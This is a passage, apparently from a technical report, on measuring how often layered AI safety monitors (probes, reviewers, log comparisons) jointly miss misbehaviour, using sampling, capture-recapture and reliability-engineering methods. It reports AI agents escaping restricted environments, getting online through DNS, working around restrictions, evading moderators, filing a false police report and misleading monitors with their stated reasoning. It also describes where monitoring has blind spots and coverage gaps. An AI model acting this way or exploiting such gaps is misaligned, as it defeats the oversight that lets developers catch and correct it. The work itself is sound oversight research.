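Studies of ordinary question answering cover many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

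These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong, not how often two monitors miss the same case. A monitor can miss a case only by raising no alert, so two monitors that miss the same case always give the same wrong answer. Two models that each get 10% of questions wrong could match on 60% of their joint errors whether those errors make up 1% of all questions or nearly 10%.

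The measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised is closer to what monitoring needs. It compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

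A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure shows how much more often two models are right or wrong on the same cases than independent models would be. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets they used. Hard questions accounted for little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

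That is consistent with Jha's finding that skilled monitors agree more, though answering general knowledge questions is very different from spotting sabotage. Both 2025 studies also found that a language model acting as judge tends to be too generous to models that make the same mistakes as it does. Goel and colleagues still found this after accounting for the accuracy of the model being judged. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful with a reviewer that resembles the model it monitors, whatever other layers they have.

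The share of cases that every model gets wrong is a more direct analogue of a combined miss rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for 67 models. The open-ended mathematics and coding tasks, and the science questions with free-form answers, included some that no model got right, so no rule for choosing among the models' answers could get them right either. Estimates from pairwise correlations put the share too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so testing monitoring layers only two at a time could also underestimate their combined miss rate. When the same science questions came with answer options, almost none were missed by every model. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, since a question no longer counts towards the share if just one of the 67 models guesses correctly.

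*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much the alert rule matters when errors overlap. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If each question were a bad transcript and each correct answer were an alert, a rule that needs a majority would miss about 16% of the transcripts, and a rule that needs one alert would miss 1.6%. Even 1.6% is far higher than independent errors would produce. Fifteen independent models that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on 0.003% of questions.

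Some published correlations can make models seem to share more blind spots than they do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors would be highly correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. Two forecasters who gave unrelated random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have errors correlated at 0.86 if half the events happened. The 0.77 is therefore little evidence of shared blind spots. Analysts can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation of misses from bad cases alone, where the right answer is always the same.

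### Shared evidence and shared conditions of failure

Monitors can fail together because they use similar models. They can also fail together because they rely on the same source of evidence, as Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. By that reasoning, a stage that reads network logs could catch misbehaviour that a second reader of the same transcript would miss.

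Researchers who cannot count joint failures can still ask under which conditions each method would fail. Dung and Mai did this for seven ways of training safe models and seven conditions that might defeat them. The table shows their verdicts on four of the methods. The first two train a model on ratings of its answers from people or from another AI system. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds and alters the activations linked to concepts such as honesty.

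| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | works | works | unclear | works |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | works |
| The model learns early to fake good values | fails | fails | works | fails |
| AI systems collude | works | fails | fails | works |
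| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Lessons from training generalise dangerously | fails | fails | fails | fails |

On these verdicts, AI feedback fails in every condition that defeats human feedback, so it adds no protection there. Representation engineering fails in only two of those five conditions. It complements debate, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai conclude that the cheap methods in current use share most of their weaknesses, and they take this as a reason to think the risk of catastrophe is higher than it may seem.

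The verdicts come from argument, and some are debatable. The paper's table marks another method, iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but the paper's text says it may be prone to both. "Fails" means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure. The probability of joint failure could be calculated as in the difficulty model, with conditions in place of cases. Someone would have to estimate how likely each condition is and how often each of the two methods fails in it, multiply those three numbers, and add up the results across conditions.

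The same method would work for monitoring. Developers could list conditions such as "the model never writes down its intention" or "the harmful act is one step in a very long transcript" and ask which layers would fail under each. The list would show which planted cases to write, though it wouldn't provide a miss rate.

### Do probes and reviewers miss different cases?

No one seems to have published a count of how often an activation probe and a text reviewer miss the same misbehaviour. The main reason to hope that they complement each other is that they take different inputs, so a probe might detect deception that a model never puts into words. Koran and colleagues likewise suggested that panels might be more resistant if they included signals from outside language models, but they didn't test this. Yang's text-matching rules and language-model judges overlapped much less than two judges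 did, but that comparison didn't involve probes.

Some cases are probably hard for both probes and reviewers to catch. If a model words reports misleadingly out of habit, without intending to, its activations and written reasoning may contain nothing about deception. If a language model labels a probe's training examples, the probe can also learn that model's blind spots, and a reviewer built on a similar model would share them.

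Google DeepMind's separate results for its probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash allow a partial check of the product rule. They concern people's requests for help with cyberattacks, but both layers classified the same five kinds of attack. With the kinds weighted equally, the probe missed 16.5% and Flash 11.5%, so the product rule gives 1.9% missed by both. Both did worst on attacks that another model had rewritten, and second worst on conversations that turn into attacks. Multiplying the miss rates within each kind and then averaging gives 2.7%, about 40% more.

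Even that figure assumes that the probe and Flash miss attacks independently within each kind. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, 9.6% of attacks would get past both, and the published rates are consistent with anything from 0 to 9.6%. The positive covariance between kinds still shows that the two monitors tended to have higher miss rates on the same kinds of attack, even though the probe reads activations and Flash reads text.

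Developers could measure the covariance by running several probes and several reviewers on the same planted cases. With ten of each, the share of probes that miss a case estimates its difficulty for probes, and the share of reviewers that miss it estimates its difficulty for reviewers. The covariance of these two shares over all cases exactly equals the average excess of the joint miss rate over the product of the separate miss rates, taken across the 100 possible pairs of a probe and a reviewer. The same calculation for pairs of different reviewers shows how much a second reviewer would overlap with the first. If the separate miss rates are similar for both kinds of pair but the probe-reviewer pairs have a much smaller excess, the probe is the better second layer. If the excess is about the same, the different inputs gave no extra protection on those cases.

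## Estimating misses in live traffic

Developers can't count the bad transcripts in live traffic that raised no alert. To estimate the number, they need either a sample of the unflagged transcripts or an assumption about how the layers' misses overlap.

The monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 is a useful example because it includes such a sample. As Diario TI notes, OpenAI's description gives no numerical detection rates, so the calculations below use invented numbers.

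### How traffic moves through OpenAI's system

The table follows the account in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: activation probes | Monitored traffic other than frontier training runs and internal Codex use | Everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| Layer 1: reviewer | Cases from layer 0, and all the traffic that skips the probes | Suspicious cases |
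| Layer 2: investigating agents | The reviewer's alerts | Possible security incidents, and behaviour worth studying |
| Layer 3: comparison with network logs and other records | Cases from sensitive workloads | Alerts for human responders |

According to Diario TI, OpenAI includes the random 5% because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This sample measures what the probes miss, but not what the reviewer misses. For workloads that skip the probes, the reviewer is the first layer, so developers need something other than the reviewer to read a separate sample of the transcripts it cleared.

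### Sampling what nobody flagged

Suppose the probes screen 1,000,000 transcripts in a week and flag 10,000, of which investigators confirm 90 as bad. Auditors then read a random 5% of the other 990,000, or 49,500 transcripts, and confirm one as bad.

If the auditors make no mistakes, each transcript they read stands for 20 unflagged ones, so about 20 bad transcripts got past the probes. The probes' detection rate, or recall, is then

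$$\frac{90}{90 + 20} \approx 82\%$$

This estimate depends on the one bad transcript the audit found. If only one had got past the probes, the sample would have had a 5% chance of including it. If 110 had got past, the sample would have had a 2.4% chance of including at most one. The 95% interval for the number missed therefore runs from 1 to about 110, and recall could be from about 45% to 99%. The interval is wide despite the large sample of 49,500 because precision depends on how many bad transcripts the audit finds.

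Even if an audit finds no bad transcripts, up to 58 could have escaped, at 95% confidence. The estimated recall would be 100%, but the true recall could be as low as 61%.

Pooling several weeks of data narrows the interval. If the same pattern continues for 20 weeks, investigators will have confirmed misbehaviour in 1,800 flagged transcripts and auditors will have found it in 20 unflagged ones. The estimate is still 82%, but the interval is now between 74% and 88%. However, it is hard to keep the models, probes and thresholds unchanged for 20 weeks. If any of them changes, the result is an average over several versions, and the latest version may be worse than that average.

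Auditors can also read more of the transcripts that they consider likely to be bad. Suppose 90,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold. The auditors read 45,000 of these and only 4,500 of the other 900,000, which is the same amount of work as before. If 18 of the 20 missed transcripts scored near the threshold, the auditors will find about nine of them, and each one found represents only two transcripts. But if they find nothing among the low-scoring transcripts, that group could still contain almost 600 bad ones at 95% confidence. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could easily get low scores from the probes, so a sample meant to detect it has to include plenty of low-scoring transcripts.

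Investigators and auditors also need to use the same definition of "bad". Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks, and that the company attributes most of the flagged events to misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than adversarial intent. If investigators confirm every unauthorised action and auditors confirm only deliberate ones, the audit will find too few misses and recall will look too high.

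### When the auditor also makes mistakes

Auditors miss things too. Let $d$ be the share of bad transcripts in the sample that they recognise, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that they wrongly confirm as bad. If a share $b$ of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the auditors will confirm a share

$$c = d\,b + f(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{c-f}{d-f}$$

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

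If the auditors recognise half of the bad transcripts and never confirm a harmless one, the estimated number of misses doubles from 20 to 40, and recall falls from 82% to 69%. False confirmations have the opposite effect, and when misbehaviour is rare, even a few can ruin the estimate. An auditor who wrongly confirms one harmless transcript in 49,500 would produce one find on average even if the probes had missed nothing. There are so few finds that developers can investigate each one thoroughly to catch false confirmations, but they can't do the same for the bad transcripts that auditors cleared, because they don't know which ones those are.

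They can measure $d$ by mixing planted cases into the sample without telling the auditors. The planted cases should be ones that the probes missed, because $d$ is the auditors' success rate on those cases rather than on bad cases in general.

In OpenAI's system, the reviewer is the first to read the sample. In the earlier test on 1,000 planted cases, the probe missed 100 and the reviewer caught 70 of those. If these were live cases, a 5% sample would contain about five of the probe's 100 misses, and the reviewer would flag three or four. Scaling that up gives an estimate of about 70 misses, which leaves out the 30 that got past both layers. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the reviewer would still find only 70 even if it read every unflagged transcript.

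To calculate a combined miss rate, developers need to include the 30 cases that both layers missed. They can estimate that number by dividing the 70 cases the reviewer caught by the reviewer's detection rate, but only if the rate was measured on cases that the probe missed. That rate is 70%, which gives a total of 100 cases, 30 more than the reviewer caught. Using the reviewer's overall detection rate of 92% would give a total of 76 and leave out most of the cases that both layers missed. Because the 70% has to come from planted cases, the correction is accurate only to the extent that those cases resemble real misbehaviour.

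The other approach is to use an auditor that relies on different evidence. METR examined an incident at Anthropic involving the model Mythos 5, in which the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. According to Diario TI, this suggests that a model's justification for an action can mislead a monitor. This is only one incident, but an auditor who reads the same justification may well accept it too. Network logs don't contain the justification. If OpenAI ran its layer 3 comparison on part of the random sample, rather than only on cases forwarded by earlier layers, it could find some of the misbehaviour that both the probes and the reviewer miss. It would still miss misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the logs.

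### Capture-recapture

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they didn't catch. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. With $n_1$ animals in the first catch, $n_2$ in the second and $m$ in both, the estimated population is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

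Epidemiologists apply the same formula to overlapping lists of patients, and developers could apply it to two layers that see the same traffic. Suppose the 1,000 bad cases from the earlier test occur in live traffic, and investigators confirm every true alert. They would then know how many cases fall in three of the four cells.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe catches | 850 | 50 |
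| Probe misses | 70 | unknown |

The formula gives $900 \times 920 / 850$, or about 974 bad cases. Investigators have seen 970 of them, so only about four seem to have got past both layers, but the real number is 30.

The estimate is too low because the formula assumes independence. It fills the empty cell with $50 \times 70 / 850 \approx 4.1$, which is the number that makes the odds ratio exactly 1. In general, the number of cases that both layers missed is

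$$\text{OR} \times \frac{50 \times 70}{850}$$

and with the true odds ratio of 7.3 this comes to 30. Positive dependence therefore makes the number of hidden cases look too small, by a factor equal to the odds ratio. Animals that avoid all traps have the same effect on a wildlife survey.

Developers can't calculate the odds ratio from the three known cells, because it also depends on the fourth, so no amount of live traffic will tell them whether the layers are independent. They can use the odds ratio from planted cases if they trust it to apply to live traffic. In the earlier test, its 95% interval was 4.4 to 12.2, which gives between 18 and 50 hidden cases. Without such a figure, the estimate of four is still a useful rough minimum, provided the dependence isn't negative.

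A second list from outside the monitoring system should be less likely to overlap with the first just because both methods catch the same kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan uses a reasoning model to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. If this method found 40 bad conversations, 30 of which the monitors had already flagged, the monitors' estimated recall would be about 75%. But users don't complain about a deception that succeeds, and both users and monitors notice a conversation more easily when it goes obviously wrong. Most training runs also have no users to complain.

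Outsiders sometimes find misbehaviour too. The Next Web reports on AI agents that edited a wiki, shared tactics for getting around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their content. OpenAI's monitoring hadn't revealed this activity. The link to OpenAI isn't proven, since it relies partly on account names that anyone could choose and on traffic from a cloud service with many other customers. Before developers count an outside report as a miss, they have to confirm that the agents were theirs and that their monitors covered those agents.

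A third layer allows analysts to estimate the dependence between pairs of layers, but they still have to make an assumption about all three together. The usual one is that the dependence between two layers is the same whether or not the third catches the case. Write $n_{110}$ for the number of cases that the first two layers catch and the third misses, and so on. The estimate for the empty cell is then

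$$\hat n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}$$

This fails badly in the earlier example of a shared blind spot, where 40 cases get past all three layers. No case in that example was caught by exactly one layer, so the numerator is zero, and so is the estimate. Every bad case the developers know of set off at least two alarms, so their protection looks excellent to them.

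### Latent-class models

A latent-class model can be fitted to the raw alerts alone, whereas capture-recapture requires investigators to separate true alerts from false ones. The model treats whether each transcript contains misbehaviour as a hidden category and estimates the miss rates and false alarm rates that best explain the pattern of alerts. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this for two medical tests used on two populations.

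For monitoring, the two populations could be two kinds of traffic, such as coding sessions and evaluations. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of bad transcripts in traffic of kind $g$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ the layers' detection rates, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their false alarm rates. If the layers are independent among bad transcripts and also among harmless ones, then

$$P_g(\text{both alert}) = \pi_g\, d_1 d_2 + (1-\pi_g)\, f_1 f_2$$

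Similar equations give the probabilities that only the first layer alerts, only the second alerts, or neither does. The four probabilities add up to 1, so each kind of traffic provides three independent figures. One kind of traffic therefore provides three figures for five unknowns (two detection rates, two false alarm rates and the share of bad transcripts). A second kind adds three figures but only one unknown, its own share of bad transcripts, so there are just enough figures to estimate all six unknowns.

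The method requires the two kinds of traffic to contain different shares of bad transcripts. It also requires each layer to have the same error rates on both, which is doubtful if agents misbehave differently in coding sessions and in evaluations. Its most serious weakness is again the assumption that the layers err independently. Suppose the probe and reviewer from the earlier test each raise false alarms on 1% of harmless transcripts, independently of each other. The table shows what the model would estimate from unlimited data.

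| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's miss rate | 10% | 7.6% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 8% | 5.5% |
| Bad cases | 1,000 | 974 |
| Bad cases that both miss | 30 | 4 |

The model overestimates how well both layers work and leaves out almost all the hidden cases. The analyst can't detect these errors from the fit, which is perfect because six unknowns can reproduce six figures exactly.

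Analysts can add terms for dependence, but then there are more unknowns than the data can determine. Adding more kinds of traffic doesn't solve this, since each is another mixture of the same bad and harmless transcripts. A collection of only bad transcripts would solve it, but that is a set of planted cases.

When misbehaviour is rare, strange but harmless transcripts can also make up most of the hidden category that best explains the alerts. Suppose 110 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, and two layers each have a false alarm rate of 1%. Both layers will flag the same 100 or so harmless transcripts if their false alarms are independent, but about 3,070 if the correlation is 0.3. The model identifies a group of transcripts on which the layers tend to agree, and only an investigation can show whether they are bad.

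### Replaying known incidents

Developers can also run their monitors on known incidents. For example, when OpenAI replayed the July break-out into Hugging Face, its monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before our models were able to access external services".

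If the strengthened monitors had missed behaviour already known to be bad, the replay would have been clear evidence of a serious gap. Passing is much weaker evidence that the monitors work. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only detection rates below 5%, and even that assumes the incident was chosen at random. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so its engineers knew what the monitors would have to catch.

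The alert also helps only if a response follows in time. The July incident began in evaluations, and outside frontier training OpenAI's alerts page people during working hours at most. An alert at seven on a Friday evening could wait 62 hours, until nine on Monday morning, while the replay's alert came a little over 30 hours before the breach. The wait would do no harm if the alert paused the workload automatically, as some critical alerts do, according to NDTV Profit. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that is in place, how useful the 30-hour lead is depends on when the alert arrives and whether it triggers a pause.

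A real incident in September also tested the response. During a live training run, a model used DNS, the internet's address look-up system, to get online from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a responder began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune.

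This incident is better evidence than the replay was that alerts can reach a person quickly, because nobody knew in advance what would happen. But it isn't evidence about the miss rate. OpenAI could report the incident because its monitors caught it, and if they had missed two similar ones that month, the public record might look the same.

Another kind of replay has the model attempt the task again instead of replaying a recording. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI withdrew it from internal use after it repeatedly worked around restrictions, then put it back into a small set of environments where it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

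The model may act differently in a rerun, as OpenAI points out in a footnote. If it behaves well, the safeguards have nothing to catch, and the run should count as neither a catch nor a miss. New misbehaviour makes a rerun more informative than a recording, but someone has to find that misbehaviour before anyone can count the misses.

The share of serious actions that the safeguards missed also depends on how developers judge severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on one machine. The command timed out and did nothing, so its severity was low judged by its result, but perhaps not judged by what the model attempted. Developers should therefore define severity before they see the results.

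Replays are most useful when developers have many recorded incidents, because they could then count how often different layers miss the same ones. Some of the incidents would be kept from the engineers who improve the monitors. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. On these tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this lead came from a prompt it had optimised for Sol.

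### Traffic that no layer reads

OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in the evaluations where the July incident happened, so no monitor missed it. The replay shows what the new monitors would do with that traffic if they received it. Google DeepMind proposes to measure coverage, meaning whether monitors receive the traffic, separately from detection and response time.

OpenAI now monitors all internal Codex traffic and every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It monitors "most workloads", in The Tribune's words, for other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use happens where monitors can see it, but it publishes no percentages. Neither statement includes a number that an analyst could use to estimate misses.

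A company can also be wrong about its own coverage. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found the gap of around 10% in OpenAI's Codex monitoring. At Anthropic, a METR researcher found that an error had left agents' calls to subagents unread, which the company fixed within a day. A random audit of monitored traffic can't reveal gaps like these, because auditors sample only from transcripts that reached the monitors. To find them, developers need to compare the number of those transcripts with a count of the model's activity from a separate source, such as billing or computing records. They need to take particular care to count work that agents start by themselves, since people may not have registered it anywhere.

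Monitoring can also be designed to cover only part of the traffic. Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and Diario TI reports that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations were in this part. If an incident shows in only one transcript, the sample has a one in 500 chance of including it. If an incident is spread over 100 transcripts, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 18%, and it takes about 350 transcripts to reach 50%. A sample this small can help estimate the rate of frequent misbehaviour, but it will rarely catch a single serious act.

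Developers discover some incidents long after they finish an estimate. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anyone who calculated July's recall in August would have left it out. Developers should therefore update old estimates with late discoveries, which also show how incomplete the first estimates were.

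Developers may not even know the number of confirmed alerts when their models are used outside the company. OpenAI runs a version of its system on some customers' use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Agreements not to retain customers' data can also limit the data available to the monitors. Without a count of confirmed alerts, like the 90 in the worked example, developers can't calculate recall even if they know the total number of alerts.

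If a company logs activity that its monitors didn't read, it can audit a random sample of those logs too. If it audits 5% of them and finds no bad transcripts, up to 58 could remain at 95% confidence, just as in monitored traffic. Activity that left no logs can't be sampled, so any figure for its misses is an assumption.

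## Bounding the combined miss rate when dependence is uncertain

Developers need a single figure for the combined miss rate to decide whether their monitoring is good enough. They can't get this figure from the design of the layers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) observed in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* that using different designs makes software more dependable but doesn't make its dependability easier to assess. Because the overlap between layers is uncertain, the figure should be an upper limit rather than a best guess.

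The methods below are ordered from most to least cautious. Most examples use the test on 1,000 planted cases, in which the probe missed 100, the reviewer missed 80, and both missed the same 30.

### Crediting only the best layer

In a parallel arrangement, the combined miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best layer, however much the layers overlap. Developers can therefore calculate an upper limit from that layer alone. The reviewer missed 80 of 1,000 cases, which puts the upper limit on the combined miss rate at about 9.6% with 95% confidence.

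Using the best single layer's miss rate as the upper limit is the safest choice if the layers have never been tested on the same cases, because it assumes nothing about dependence. But it ignores any misbehaviour that only the other layers catch. Developers can lower the limit slightly by using the best layer's miss rate within each category of misbehaviour. For Google DeepMind's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this lowers the limit from 11.5% to 9.6%, ignoring sampling error, because the probe was better on some kinds of attack and Flash on others. This method requires knowing how common each category is in real use.

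Best-layer credit is wrong for a cascade, which can miss as many cases as both layers' misses added together, or 18% here.

The limit can also be too low if developers pick the best layer after seeing the results. If five layers each miss 10% of cases and developers test each one on a different set of 100, the lowest measured miss rate will typically be around 6.5%. Choosing the layer in advance avoids this.

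### Using the measured joint miss rate

Both layers missed the same 30 of the 1,000 cases, so the upper limit for the joint miss rate is about 4.1%. This is less than half the limit from the reviewer alone, and it doesn't assume independence, because it comes from counting the joint misses directly.

The limit assumes that the 1,000 cases are independent of one another. If they come from only 100 templates, as in the earlier example, the limit rises to 7.6%. It also applies only to the versions and thresholds that developers tested, and to the mix of misbehaviour in the test.

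Multiplying the two layers' upper limits, 11.7% and 9.6%, gives 1.1%. This is well below the 3% measured in the test, so the product can't be used as an upper limit on the combined miss rate.

### Borrowing a common-cause factor

Sometimes developers can't run every layer on the same cases, perhaps because one layer is too expensive or has just changed. Engineers in the nuclear and process industries have a similar problem with backup equipment, which rarely fails in enough numbers at one plant to measure joint failures. They often assume that a fixed share $b$ of each component's failures has a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. (They usually write this share as β and call it the beta factor.) For two layers that each miss a share $p$ of bad cases,

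$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx b\,p + \bigl[(1-b)\,p\bigr]^2$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $b = 0.1$, shared causes contribute 1% to the combined miss rate and independent misses contribute 0.81%. The total is about 1.8%, compared with 1% under the product rule.

For more layers, the exponent 2 becomes the number of layers, but the term $bp$ stays the same. Ten layers with these values would still miss 1% of cases, whereas the product rule gives one in ten billion. This floor on the miss rate is the method's main attraction. But the result is only as accurate as the value of $b$, which engineers get in several ways.

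One way to estimate dependence is to count failures that shared a cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, looking for components of the same type that had failed from the same root cause within a specified time. Their suggested common-cause factors run from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The industry's handbook had given 5% to 7%, so many calculations for backup equipment had probably been too optimistic. Earlier values had come mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. For certain types of component, some installations had no common-cause failures and others had a great many.

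The nuclear industry has a longer record. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, used 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures at American plants between 1997 and 2015. In groups of two components, about 2% of failure events disabled both. Each of those events involves two component failures, so they account for about 4% of *component* failures, which is the share $b$ measures. For groups of three, Ma and colleagues estimated that about 1.4% of events disabled two components and 0.5% disabled all three, a distinction that a single $b$ can't represent.

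A checklist can supply the β-factor when there are no data. The one in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions, such as whether the signal cables of different channels run separately. The answers earn points that determine the factor. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, criticise the standard for not explaining the basis for the points. They also describe a method that caps the factor at 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the company's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor.

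AI monitoring has no comparable failure record. Engineers find a stuck valve at its next test and can take it apart to learn why it stuck, but a monitor's miss goes unrecorded unless somebody discovers the misbehaviour in another way. Monitors also change too quickly to build up such a record. Even for nuclear equipment, Ma and colleagues relied on data from 1997 onwards to reflect current practice, and developers may replace a reviewer's underlying model several times in one year.

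Existing comparisons suggest that no single factor would work anyway. Fitting the formula gives a $b$ of about 0.47 for the two overlapping language-model judges in Yang's experiment, far above the industrial values, but roughly zero for one of those judges and the text-matching rules. A checklist for AI monitors could also easily give credit for the wrong things. It would probably include whether the monitors use models from different families, which made no measurable difference to detection in Jha's experiment.

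A borrowed factor of 0.1 is therefore not a cautious default for AI layers. We can use it to test how much a conclusion depends on overlap, but we shouldn't use it to set an upper limit.

### Simulating the uncertain quantities

Analysts can also treat every input as uncertain. They draw a plausible miss rate for each layer and a plausible strength of dependence, calculate the joint miss rate, and repeat this thousands of times. They then use the value that 95% of the results fall below as the upper limit.

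If the inputs come from the 1,000-case test, the simulation gives about 4%, almost the same as the limit from counting joint misses, because both use the same evidence. Simulation is more useful when the evidence comes from different sources, for example when developers have measured each layer on thousands of cases but have run both layers together on only a few hundred.

An analyst who ignores dependence gets an upper limit of about 1% from the same test, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Analysts should therefore show how the result changes with each input. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their measured values. Dependence is given as an odds ratio, which was 7.3 in the test.

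| Input | Range | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's miss rate | 8.2% to 12.0% | 2.6% to 3.4% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 6.4% to 9.9% | 2.5% to 3.6% |
| Odds ratio, using the test's 95% interval | 4.4 to 12.2 | 2.3% to 3.8% |
| Odds ratio, if only negative dependence is ruled out | 1 to infinity | 0.8% to 8.0% |

Without a joint test of the layers, the estimated combined miss rate varies tenfold with the assumed dependence between them, and its upper limit depends largely on the analyst's choice of distribution for the odds ratio. Experts can estimate how much the layers' misses overlap, but the combined rate then rests on their judgement rather than on measurement.

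The *errors* in the two estimated miss rates can also be correlated, for example if the planted cases were too easy for both layers. Suppose each layer's true miss rate is either 5% or 15%, with equal probability, and the layers miss independently given those rates. If the two rates are unrelated, the expected joint miss rate is 1%. If they are always equal, it is 1.25%. A simulation that draws the two rates separately omits this increase.

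### A layer that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

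Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "possibly perfect" if it may have no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is *not* perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

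$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The probability that A fails on a given demand can be multiplied by the probability that B has a fault, because B either has a fault or doesn't, however hard the demand is. The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels can't be multiplied this way, because both tend to fail on the same hard cases.

Assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and their beliefs about them may be linked. If they see A fail in testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B as well. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for causes common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if such a cause exists:

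$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates, given that there is no common cause. With $C$ at one in 100,000, $P_A$ at one in 1,000 and $P_B$ at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$. If engineers reduced $P_A$ and $P_B$ to one in 10,000 each, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

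British assessors often reject any claim below a fixed limit of about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and Littlewood and Rushby use such a limit to choose $C$. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a "quasi-perfect" channel, but the linked beliefs remain a difficulty.

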